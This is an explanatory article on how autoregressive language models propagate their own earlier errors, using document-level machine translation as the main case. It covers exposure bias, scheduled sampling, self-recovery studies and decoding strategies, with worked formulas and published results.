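# Error propagation when a language model reads its own earlier output, with translation as the main case

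## How a model comes to read its own mistakes

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a simple routine picks one and adds it to the text. Chat assistants, coding agents and most modern translation systems produce long outputs by repeating this step thousands of times. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely, which is called error propagation. Much of the evidence about it comes from translation, where documents divide naturally into sentences and a human translation is often available for comparison.

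### From tokens to documents

An autoregressive model produces text in pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on the input and all the tokens so far. Suppose a model has to translate "I found the key" into German. It reads the English and picks "Ich". It then reads the English plus "Ich" and picks "habe", and so on until it picks a marker that ends the sentence. The online essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that the function that computes the probabilities never changes along the way. Only the context changes, which is everything the model reads when it produces the next token, including its own earlier output. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes each chosen token as "irrevocably appended" to the text that conditions all later choices. In training, the preceding words mostly come from correct human text, which does not prepare the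 model to read its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Documents repeat the pattern on a larger scale. Zhang, Luan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Transformer Translation Model with Document-Level Context*, write the probability of a translated document as a product with one factor per sentence. If X is the source document and y₁ to yₙ are the translated sentences, then

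P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The third factor, for example, is the probability of the third translated sentence given the whole source document and the first two translations.

The formula is the ordinary chain rule of probability, and it holds whoever wrote the earlier sentences. But when a system is translating a new document, y₁ and y₂ are its own earlier translations, which form an own-output context. Zhang and colleagues left earlier translations out altogether, because errors in one translated sentence would otherwise carry over to the next. Their system reads only the earlier sentences in the original language (source context). Systems built on large language models often do read their own earlier translations. *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025), a survey of translation with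 such models, describes setups that translate a document over many turns of one conversation, with the translations from earlier turns still in the context.

### One wrong noun

In German, the pronoun for "it" has to match the noun's grammatical gender: "er" for masculine, "sie" for feminine and "es" for neuter. The following example is invented.

| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
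| English | I found the key. | It was under the mat. |
| Correct German | Ich habe den Schlüssel gefunden. | Er lag unter der Matte. |
| German with the error | Ich habe die Taste gefunden. | Sie lag unter der Matte. |

The English word "key" can mean the object that opens a door ("Schlüssel", masculine) or a key on a keyboard ("Taste", feminine). In the last row, the system wrongly picks "Taste". With "die Taste" in its context, it then makes a second error in the next sentence, writing "sie" where the correct translation has "er". The second sentence is still good German and agrees with the first, and a human translator who had to continue from "Ich habe die Taste gefunden" would also write "sie". The same dependence on earlier output leads the system to write "er" after "Schlüssel" and "sie" after "Taste".

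Preventing a system from reading its earlier output does not solve the problem. A system that translates each sentence alone cannot tell which pronoun fits. In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) found that "it" was aligned with "es" 33% of the time in their training data, with "sie" 8% and with "er" 6%. Such a system will therefore tend to write "es", which is wrong after either noun. A system that also reads the earlier English text can use the word "key" and may well write "er". That pronoun matches the correct translation, but if the first German sentence already contains "Taste", "er" has no masculine noun to refer to. To agree reliably with its own German, a system has to read that German, including any mistakes in it.

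In *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017) tested how English-French systems choose a pronoun when the preceding translation may contain a wrong noun. In one item, the English speaker complains about flies and then offers to kill "it". The test supplies a French translation of the first sentence and records which of two pronouns the system rates as more probable in the next. Some of the supplied translations use the right noun, while others use "araignées" (spiders) or "papillons" (butterflies). When the noun is wrong, the test still counts the pronoun that agrees with it as the better answer, and labels it "semi-correct". A system that ignores context scores 50% by design, and the best system reached 72.5%. That system's translations are more coherent, but it is also more likely to follow a wrong noun with a wrong pronoun that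 agrees with it.

The same pattern occurs in chess as well as with pronouns. *Contra LeCun* reproduces an argument from a commenter who describes asking ChatGPT to play and annotate chess. At some point the program writes that a queen has been captured when it has not, and it bases its later moves on that error until the game stops making sense.

### The arithmetic of compounding

The simplest calculation treats a long output as a series of steps, each of which succeeds with the same probability p. If no mistake can ever be repaired, the chance that all t steps succeed is pᵗ. At p = 0.99, a run of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. Setting pᵗ equal to a target probability s and solving for t gives the length that a system completes with that probability:

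t = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the formula gives 69 steps, the length at which success and failure are equally likely. For p = 0.999, it gives 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) interpret this formula optimistically, arguing that once accuracy per step is high, a small improvement greatly increases the length of task a model can finish.

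Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and then also a leading AI scientist at Meta, drew the opposite lesson. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) defines e as the probability that any one token leads outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which is the same formula with e = 1−p. He concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could help. He was still making the argument at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

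Sinha and colleagues use the same simplifications in their own formula and state them explicitly. They assume that accuracy per step is constant and independent of what happened earlier, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error means failure. LeCun concedes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that independence is "a very strong assumption".

The assumption that errors are independent also describes text poorly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that grammar and nearby words nearly determine most tokens, while a small share carry the decisions that matter. It cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If each of a text's 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of a flawless text is about 0.004%. If only 90 of them can be wrong, it is 40%. The paper also predicts that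 errors will cluster, because the tokens that follow a mistake on a decisive token will fit that mistake, as "sie" does with "Taste". Its model combines other people's results, and the paper acknowledges that the model's quantities have not yet been measured together on one benchmark. The clustering is still the important part here, because if errors were independent, one could not lead to another.

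The no-recovery assumption is harder to judge, because "recovery" can mean that the output no longer contains the error or that the error no longer affects what comes later. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds the assumption into a formal measure of distance between the model's output and the correct one, which later tokens can never reduce. This is reasonable for a finished translation, which still contains an error if "Taste" appears once and every later sentence has "Schlüssel". But a reply beneath *Contra LeCun* points out that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The wrong answer stays in the text but no longer affects the final answer. In practice, a translator needs to know whether an error in sentence 11 makes an error in sentence 12 more likely, and pᵗ has no term for that.

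### A model with memory of one sentence

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes to test its assumptions against a rival: a process that moves between two states, on track and off track, with some chance of getting back at each step. A version of this for translation takes two numbers. Let a be the chance of an error right after a correct sentence, and b the chance of an error right after a wrong one. In the long run some share r of sentences is wrong, and that share has to satisfy

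r = a(1−r) + br, and therefore r = a / (1−b+a)

The first term counts errors that follow a correct sentence, and the second counts errors that follow a wrong one. The opening sentence has an error chance of a. The table keeps a at 2% and varies b. These values are illustrative, not estimated from any system.

| b: error chance after a wrong sentence | Long-run error rate | Average run of wrong sentences | Error rate at sentence 10 |
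|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 2 | 3.8% |
| 98% | 50% | 50 | 17% |

When b equals a, earlier errors don't affect later sentences. At b = 50%, an error is 25 times as likely after a wrong sentence as after a correct one, but the overall error rate less than doubles because half of all wrong sentences are followed by a correct one. The rate climbs steeply only when recovery becomes rare, and it reaches 100% at b = 100%, LeCun's case of no recovery.

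The chance that a document has no errors is the same in all three rows, because b applies only after an error. For 50 sentences it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. An evaluation that counts only perfect outputs therefore cannot detect error propagation, however strong.

### Telling propagation from its look-alikes

Suppose someone plots the quality of a system's output against length and the curve falls. Error propagation is one possible cause among several.

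A constant error rate is enough to produce such a curve if the plot shows the share of documents that are entirely correct, because a longer document has more chances to contain an error. Scoring each sentence separately avoids this problem, because under a constant rate the fortieth sentence is no more likely to be wrong than the fourth. Mild propagation can also look like a constant rate. In the row with b = 50%, the error rate settles at 3.8% within a few sentences, so the averages alone would look like those of a slightly weaker system with independent errors.

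Another possible cause is the length of the context itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in arithmetic, question answering and coding, and put filler between the given facts and the question. They checked separately whether the model could still recite the problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when a mask stopped the model from attending to the filler. The size of the effect varied a lot. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school mathematics and nothing on a task of adding three listed numbers. These models are well behind today's best, so the figures do not transfer directly. But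 they show that quality can decline along a document even when all the earlier translations are perfect, simply because there are more of them to read.

Error propagation, strictly defined, is the harm that mistakes in the context cause beyond the harm from the context's length. A rising error rate alone doesn't demonstrate it. In the row with b = 98%, the rate goes from 2% at the first sentence to 17% at the tenth and 44% at the fiftieth, but damage from length could produce a similar rise. Runs of errors aren't enough evidence either, because a passage full of legal terms or wordplay will produce several bad sentences in a row even if the system translates each one in isolation.

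To separate the causes, an experimenter can keep the sentence to translate and the length of the context fixed, change only whether the context contains errors, and see whether the next output gets worse. Sinha and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simple arithmetic task. They used the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. In translation, the closest equivalent is to replace the system's earlier sentences with a correct human translation, called a reference context. This isolates the effect of errors less well, because a human translation also differs from the system's in style and word choice.

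### What the scores measure

All of these comparisons require scoring translations, and the common metrics differ in how much of a propagated error they detect.

BLEU, the oldest metric in wide use, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the single words and the sequences of two, three and four words that it shares with a reference translation. It lowers the score of outputs that are too short. "Sie lag unter der Matte" shares four of its five words with the reference "Er lag unter der Matte" and, leaving out punctuation, scores 67. A harmless synonym in the same position would lower the score just as much. Over a test set of thousands of sentences, a few dozen wrong pronouns barely change the score. COMET is a neural network trained on human quality ratings. It estimates quality from the source, the output and the reference, and penalizes a good paraphrase less than BLEU does. In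 its usual form it scores one sentence at a time, so it has no access to the noun a pronoun refers to when that noun is in another sentence.

For this reason researchers also measure accuracy on words that depend on context. Müller and colleagues built 12,000 test items around the English "it", 4,000 each for "er", "sie" and "es". Each item pairs a correct German sentence with copies that differ only in the pronoun (and any words that must agree with it), and the system passes if it assigns the correct version the highest probability. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review, reports that systems that read context beat those that do not by up to 20 percentage points on a pronoun test of this kind, while BLEU barely changed. *On Search Strategies for Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2023) instead checks the translations that systems produce, both for pronoun gender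 and for formality, which is whether "you" becomes the polite "Sie" or the familiar "du". Other tests measure consistent word choice. One of Bawden and colleagues' items uses "crazy" in two successive sentences, and a system passes only if it scores the translation that repeats the first sentence's French word higher, whether that word was "dingue" or "fou".

These measures can score the same sentence differently. BLEU counts "sie" after "Taste" as an error because the reference has "er", while a test of the semi-correct kind counts it as a success. A change that makes a system rely more on its own earlier output can therefore raise one score and lower another.

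The standard pronoun tests also don't measure what happens when a system reads its own output. When Müller and colleagues score a system, they give it the reference translation of the preceding sentences, so the accuracy they report assumes error-free earlier translations. They wrote in 2018 that how far accuracy drops when the system reads its own translations instead was an open question.

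## Errors within a single translated sentence

Researchers first studied this problem inside single sentences. Most neural translation systems of the mid-2010s handled one sentence at a time, so the only output of their own that they read was the beginning of the sentence they were writing. Developers trained them by teacher forcing, a method that Williams and Zipser published in 1989. At each position the model receives the source sentence and the correct preceding words from a human translation, and training raises the probability of the correct next word. For a source sentence x and a reference translation y₁ to yₙ, training minimizes the sum over all positions t of

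−log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Everything to the right of the bar is human text, but in use the model reads its own earlier words in place of y₁ to yₜ₋₁. The words before a given position are called the prefix, whoever wrote them.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the correct prefixes a model reads in training and the prefixes it generates in use, and error propagation is its supposed result. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, note that the literature often mentions the two together although they are different concepts. Either can occur without the other. A model that never read its own mistakes in training may still recover after making one. An error can also spread without exposure bias. Correct German text would use "sie" after "Taste", so a model that has wrongly written "Taste" will tend to continue with "sie" however well its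 training matched its use.

### Which half of the sentence is worse

By 2018 researchers knew that systems writing from left to right usually translated the beginning of a sentence better than the end, and they mostly blamed error propagation. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second set of models to write each translation backwards, from last word to first. If accumulated errors cause the decline, these models should do worse on the left half of the sentence, which they write last.

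The researchers removed the final full stop, split each translation in half and computed BLEU for each half. They also gave the left-to-right models reference words as the prefix at every position, so no earlier mistake could carry over. The source sentences were in English, except for translations into English, which were from German.

| Target language | Left to right: left half / right half | Right to left: left half / right half | Left to right, reference prefix: left half / right half |
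|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.17 / 8.39 | 9.41 / 7.83 | 10.71 / 9.25 |
| German | 7.90 / 6.60 | 7.11 / 6.45 | 9.43 / 8.36 |
| Chinese | 7.41 / 5.91 | 7.01 / 5.77 | 9.11 / 8.55 |
| Japanese | 7.90 / 8.70 | 7.45 / 9.24 | 9.91 / 11.52 |

The scores are low because each half was compared with a full-length reference. In English, German and Chinese, the left half scores higher whether the model writes left to right or right to left. In Japanese, the right half scores higher in both cases. The order of writing therefore cannot explain which half scores higher.

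Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between English and Japanese to branching, the direction in which a language adds detail. English is right-branching, meaning it tends to name the main thing first and put modifiers after it. Japanese does the reverse. The researchers suggest that the part of the sentence with the main subject has a more regular structure and is easier to predict. In their English training data, the left half had the more common three-word sequences, on average, in 56% of sentences, and the right half did in 38%. In the Japanese data, the left half had the more common sequences in 38% of sentences and the right half in 52%. The left halves of English sentences also contained more grammatical links between their own words, as did the right halves of Japanese sentences.

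Error propagation still affects the scores. Correct prefixes improve both halves, but they help more in the half that the model writes second. In Chinese, for example, the left half gains 1.70 points and the right half 2.64. In Turkish, another left-branching language, the left half scores higher with the system's own prefixes, but the right half scores higher with reference prefixes, by 7.96 to 7.44. In Turkish, the effect of propagation is strong enough to hide the effect of the language.

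Wu and colleagues conclude that the literature overstates error propagation and that the characteristics of the language play "a more important role", but they don't put a percentage on either cause. The table allows a rough estimate. In English, the left half scores 1.78 points higher than the right with the model's own prefixes and 1.46 points higher with correct ones, so correct prefixes remove about 18% of the gap. They also remove 18% in German, but 63% in Chinese, so the conclusion fits English and German better than Chinese.

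Even these figures may be too high. Li and Lu (2021), in *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation*, stress that a sentence has many valid translations. A reference prefix removes mistakes, but it also steers the model towards the reference's wording, which raises the BLEU score. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the model's own prefix had been a flawless translation in different words.

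### Mixing the model's own words into training

If the mismatch in training is the cause, an obvious remedy is to let the model read some of its own words while it is still learning. Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2015 under the name scheduled sampling. Li and Lu describe the version for Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, which passes over each training sentence twice. Take the English sentence "I found the key yesterday" and the reference "Gestern habe ich den Schlüssel gefunden". (The example is invented.)

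1. In the first pass, the model reads the correct prefix at every position and predicts the next word. Suppose it predicts "Ich" instead of "Gestern" at the start, and the reference word everywhere else.
2. At each position, a random draw keeps the reference word with probability a and otherwise substitutes the model's prediction. If it substitutes the first word, the mixed sentence is "Ich habe ich den Schlüssel gefunden".
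3. In the second pass, the model reads the mixed sentence as its prefix, and training raises the probability of the reference word at each position.
4. Over the course of training, a falls from 1 towards 0, so the model reads more and more of its own predictions.

A common schedule sets the share of reference words the model reads to a = k / (k + e^(i/k)), where i is the training step. With k = 20,000, this share is 99% at step 100,000, 48% at step 200,000 and under 1% at step 300,000.

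This schedule treats every position in the sentence alike. In *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021) argued that it should vary by position, because in real use errors accumulate towards the end of the sentence. They measured word accuracy at each position, once with correct prefixes and once with the model's own, and found that the gap grew at later positions. Their method keeps the reference word at position t with probability 0.99ᵗ, which is 90% at the tenth word and 37% at the hundredth. Another version makes this decline steeper as training proceeds.

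The same team took a different approach in *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2021). They had noticed that about 70% of the predictions from the first pass matched the reference words, so much of the training meant to expose the model to errors contained none. In this method, the model reads its own prediction only where it gives the correct next word a probability between 0.9 and 0.95. Above 0.95, it reads a random word from the same target sentence, which imitates repetition and bad word order. Both papers report results on the same English-German test.

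| Training method | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 27.90 | |
| Ordinary scheduled sampling | 28.40 | +0.50 |
| Scheduled by position in the sentence | 28.83 | +0.93 |
| Scheduled by position and training step | 28.98 | +1.08 |
| Scheduled by confidence | 28.80 | +0.90 |
| Scheduled by confidence, with random words | 28.91 | +1.01 |

The gains are real but small, and BLEU alone cannot show that they come from less error propagation. The evidence is stronger for the position schedule. On separate validation data it scored 28.16, against 27.48 for a model that read its own predictions half the time at every position. Reversing the schedule, so that most errors came early in the sentence, lowered the score to 27.25. The advantage over teacher forcing also grew with sentence length, as expected if the method reduces accumulated errors. A model that read only its own predictions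 did worse than one trained by teacher forcing alone.

### Two objections to scheduled sampling

In the invented example, the model reads "Ich habe" and training pushes it to write "ich" next, because "ich" is the third word of the reference. The model had begun a correct sentence with a different word order, and training pushed it into the ungrammatical "Ich habe ich". *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* (Xu, Niu and Carpuat, 2019) identifies this as a basic flaw in the method, which assumes that the reference and the model's words line up position by position.

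Their alternative lets the model write its own full translation. For each reference word, it then computes weights that estimate where in that translation the word belongs, and training raises the word's probability mainly at those places. The method gained 0.5 BLEU from German to English, 0.7 from English to German and 1.0 from Vietnamese to English, while ordinary scheduled sampling changed the same scores by +0.06, −0.08 and +0.38. These results come from small recurrent networks, an older design, so they are only loosely comparable with Liu and colleagues' results. Still, the comparison suggests that the benefit of ordinary scheduled sampling depends a good deal on the setup.

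Ferenc Huszár raised a different objection to scheduled sampling in 2015. He argued that if the words in the prefix are often wrong, a model can reduce its training loss by ignoring them. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) tested this in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*. One of their two tests traced each prediction back through the network to measure how much it depended on the source words and how much on the prefix, as shares adding up to 1. They compared the model's own prefixes with random ones, which were valid target-language text unrelated to the source. Models trained by teacher forcing relied less on the source as the prefix grew longer, especially when the prefix was random. Models trained with scheduled sampling relied more on the source with both kinds of prefix. They therefore gave the prefix less weight, as Huszár had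 argued, but did not ignore it entirely.

Korakakis and Vlachos consider this shift useful in translation, since the prefix may be wrong while the source stays the same. In their other test, however, scheduled sampling made the German-English Transformer slightly better at continuing its own text but much worse at continuing a human translator's. As Wu and colleagues had done, they gave the models correct prefixes at test time. The model trained by teacher forcing improved from 34.08 BLEU with its own prefixes to 35.96 with correct ones, while the model trained with scheduled sampling fell from 34.65 to 29.84.

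The researchers interpret this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network learns a new one. To limit it they used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ is one of the network's adjustable numbers, θⱼ* is its value at the end of teacher forcing, Fⱼ estimates how much that number matters for predicting from correct prefixes, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. The penalty allows only small changes to numbers that matter a lot for correct prefixes and leaves the others free to change. With it, the German-English model scored 35.19 with its own prefixes and 33.17 with correct ones. These results improve on scheduled sampling in both conditions and support the forgetting explanation. But the model still did worse with correct prefixes than with its own, so the penalty only partly solved the problem.

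### Do errors accumulate or fade?

The remedies assume that a model's own prefixes seriously harm what it writes next. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) questioned that assumption for open-ended text, where a model continues a Wikipedia article without a source sentence to keep it on topic. The model received a short prompt from a real article, followed by 20 to 100 more tokens from either the article or its own output. The researchers scored the next 20 tokens and divided the score after real text by the score after the model's own text. If errors accumulate, this ratio should rise above 1 and keep rising as the prefix gets longer.

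Measured with BLEU, the ratio barely changed, from 0.998 after 20 tokens to 1.003 after 100, with an uncertainty of about 0.005. Only the ratio based on a measure of variety drifted slightly upward, from 1.002 to 1.010. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), also had people rate the continuations from 0 to 5. After 60 tokens, quality averaged 3.61 with real prefixes and 3.59 with the model's own, while consistency with the preceding text averaged 3.93 and 3.80, respectively.

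The model did respond to its prefix. When He et al. shuffled the words of a real prefix, the ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.10. The longer the model then wrote before being scored, the smaller the damage. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it offsets the harm from exposure bias.

However, the model recovers only ordinary-looking prose. In one published sample, a model continuing its own biography of an air force officer wrote that he flew Mitsubishi Zero fighters, which were Japanese. The sentence is fluent and fits a military biography, so a score based on word overlap is unlikely to penalize it much. He et al. acknowledge another limitation of their test, which a model that ignored all preceding words would easily pass.

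Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with the help of a theory from robotics and other fields where a machine learns by imitating an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per step when it reads correct text, T the number of steps, and R the total error when it reads its own output. Then

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

At the lower bound, earlier mistakes cause no later ones. At the upper bound, which is the worst case, the model has a chance ε of going wrong at each of T steps, and a single mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε at 1% and T at 50, the expected number of errors lies between 0.5 and 25. Unlike the pᵗ calculation, these bounds do not require errors to be independent. The range is wide, so a given model's place in it has to be measured.

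Arora and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as it continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the expert, and they defined error as the gap between the two models' log probabilities. Total error grew faster than length, in a curve they describe as near-quadratic. It was 61% above the lower bound when GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, and 39% above when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's fit to text, does not measure this accumulation because researchers compute it with correct prefixes.

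An excess of 61% is substantial, but the upper bound would allow an excess of several hundred times the minimum over passages of this length, so the model was much closer to no accumulation than to the worst case. The disagreement with He and colleagues probably comes in part from the measurements. He and colleagues stopped at prefixes of 100 tokens, while Arora and colleagues followed texts about five times as long. The log probability gap also has no upper limit, so a few passages that went badly wrong can dominate the average. The choice of GPT-2's expert matters too, since a model trained on Wikipedia may assign unreliable probabilities to text that has drifted far from Wikipedia's.

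### Unfamiliar text

In translation, the damage depends heavily on whether the text resembles the training data. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-English systems on medical documents and tested them on other medical documents and on legal texts, computer manuals, the Koran and film subtitles. Hallucinations, which they defined as translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, made up 1 to 2% of the output on medical text and 33 to 35% on the rest. One system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

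To see how this happens, the researchers compared the probabilities that a system gave, at each position, to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the random sentence was about as probable. Once a translation begins with "Do not", each further word of a leaflet is plausible given the words before it, and the source has too little influence to prevent it. On medical text, the system favored the correct opening much more strongly, so it rarely made this error.

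Wang and Sennrich then trained the systems further with minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias. The model wrote four translations of each sentence, and training shifted probability towards those with higher BLEU scores. This lowered hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another, while BLEU on medical text hardly changed. Exposure bias therefore explains some of the hallucinations, but most remained even though the final stage of training avoided it. The result also suggests that earlier experiments disagree about the importance of exposure bias because a test on familiar text can miss most of the harm.

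### What carries over to large language models

Large language models still learn mainly by predicting the next token of existing text, which is teacher forcing. Many then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces complete answers and training favours those that score well. As in minimum risk training, the model learns from text it wrote itself, which may be one reason why models that reason before answering are better at resisting their earlier mistakes. The numbers from these older experiments do not transfer to current models, because the older networks were tiny by comparison and far fewer subjects are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet than to one trained only on medical documents.

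The method of replacing a model's own prefix with a correct one carries over, and so does the difficulty of interpreting the results. In Korakakis and Vlachos's models, correct text could even make the output worse.

The trade-off in scheduled sampling is harder to accept in whole-document translation. Within a sentence, a model can rely less on its own words because the source contains most of what it needs. Across sentences, a model that had learned to discount its earlier German sentences would be less likely to repeat a mistake, but would also lose the information it needs to choose between "er" and "sie".

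## Seven ways to carry translations from one sentence to the next

Many of the first neural systems that used context from beyond a single sentence left out their own earlier translations. Zhang and colleagues did so to avoid error propagation. Their system used the two preceding source sentences instead, which raised its BLEU score from 45.97 to 47.93 in Chinese-English translation and from 35.15 to 36.04 in French-English. They did not test using earlier translations. For the risk of error propagation, they relied on *Exploiting Cross-Sentence Context for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), where the only evidence is a footnote. In it, Wang, Tu and colleagues wrote that earlier translations had harmed quality in preliminary experiments because of "serious error propagation problems", but they gave no figures.

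Zhang and colleagues also argued that the earlier source sentences convey the same information as their translations. The source sentences do convey roughly the same meaning, but they don't show word choices, such as whether the translation used "Schlüssel" or "Taste".

Other early results were mixed. *A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (Maruf, Saleh and Haffari, 2019) describes one team that saw quality fall when it used more of the earlier translations, and several later teams that found them as useful as the source. Yamagishi and Komachi suspected that the poor results came from the network designs in *Improving Context-aware Neural Machine Translation with Target-side Context* (2019). Their system saves the internal states from which it wrote the previous sentence and uses them while writing the next one. The earlier translations helped with this design.

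### The strategies and their costs

A trained model can use earlier translations in several ways, and papers often did not specify which one was used. *On Search Strategies for Document-Level Neural Machine Translation*, by Christian Herold and Hermann Ney of RWTH Aachen University, compares seven. One of them needs a human translation, so only the other six work on a new document. The models are small translation networks with 51 to 60 million parameters, not large language models. Each was trained to translate three adjacent sentences together, separated by a special token.

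Let xᵢ be the i-th source sentence and yᵢ its translation. Full-segment decoding cuts the document into separate blocks of three sentences and looks for the most probable translation of each block:

(y₁, y₂, y₃) = argmax P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃)

Here "argmax" means the choice with the highest probability. Checking every possible translation would take too long, so the system uses beam search, which keeps the 12 best partial translations as it goes. The next block starts afresh at x₄, so an error in sentence 2 can affect sentence 3 but not sentence 4.

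Last-sentence decoding moves the three-sentence window forward by one sentence at a time and computes

(yᵢ₋₂, yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ) = argmax P(yᵢ₋₂, yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ | xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

The model keeps yᵢ and discards the other two translations, which it must make again for the next window. This method is called regeneration, and researchers later tried it on Arabic-to-English translation with Llama 2, a large language model. First-sentence decoding uses the same windows but keeps only the first translation in each, so the model translates that sentence with source text after it but no context before it.

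In two-pass decoding, a sentence-level system first drafts every sentence independently. If dᵢ is the draft of sentence i, the document-level model then computes

yᵢ = argmax P(y | xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, dᵢ₋₂, dᵢ₋₁)

Sequential decoding replaces the drafts with the system's own finished translations:

yᵢ = argmax P(y | xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, yᵢ₋₂, yᵢ₋₁)

Sequential decoding reuses the model's earlier output. The model reads only two earlier translations for each sentence, but an error can still pass from sentence 1 to sentence 3, then to sentence 5, and so on to the end of the document. Errors cannot spread this way in two-pass decoding, because no draft depends on another. A variant of sequential decoding keeps the 12 best versions of the whole translation so far, so a version ranked second after sentence 4 can still rank first after sentence 5.

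The seventh strategy replaces yᵢ₋₂ and yᵢ₋₁ with the reference translations of the two preceding sentences. Herold and Ney call it "cheating" and use it only for analysis. They also run the model without context, so that it computes P(y | xᵢ).

They measure computation by how many times the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, runs. It runs once per token, so a document of 100 sentences with 20 tokens each takes 2,000 steps with full-segment or sequential decoding, 4,000 with two-pass decoding, 6,000 with last-sentence or first-sentence decoding, and 24,000 with the 12-version variant. The last figure overstates the waiting time, since a computer with enough capacity can extend all 12 versions at once.

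Some systems combine these strategies. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019), a base model drafts the current sentence, and a second model revises the draft while reading its revisions of the preceding sentences. The drafts don't depend on each other, but an error in one revision can still spread to later ones.

### Independent drafts against reused translations

Herold and Ney tested the strategies on news articles (English to German, about 330,000 training sentence pairs), TED talks (English to Italian, about 232,000) and film and television subtitles (English to German, about 22.5 million). To score pronouns, they had the systems translate Müller and colleagues' 12,000 test items and computed F1, which combines the share of a system's pronouns that are correct with the share of the reference translation's pronouns that the system reproduces. They also used F1 to score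 formality on the subtitles.

| Strategy | BLEU: news | BLEU: TED | BLEU: subtitles | Pronoun F1: news model | Pronoun F1: subtitle model | Formality F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level system | 32.8 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 59.4 |
| No context | 33.4 | 34.0 | 36.9 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 59.7 |
| Full segment | 33.4 | 34.3 | 38.2 | – | – | 60.8 |
| Last sentence | 33.4 | 34.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
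| First sentence | 33.4 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 44.9 | 43.0 | 59.2 |
| Two-pass | 32.8 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 55.6 | 65.1 | 59.9 |
| Sequential | 33.0 | 34.6 | 37.7 | 56.1 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| Sequential, 12 versions | 33.0 | 34.5 | 38.3 | 56.1 | 66.3 | 60.6 |
| Reference context | 32.2 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 73.7 | 73.2 |

Two-pass decoding scored 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU lower than sequential decoding on all three test sets and slightly lower on pronouns, with twice the computation. It should have scored higher if error propagation did serious harm here. Regenerating the context with last-sentence decoding tripled the computation and gained at most 0.4 BLEU over sequential decoding, with almost identical pronoun scores. Herold and Ney trained each model only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

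Independent drafting thus had no benefit in this experiment, but errors had little chance to accumulate. The model never read more than two earlier translations. The pronoun items are also separate excerpts from different documents, so a mistake could not carry through a long text before reaching the pronoun.

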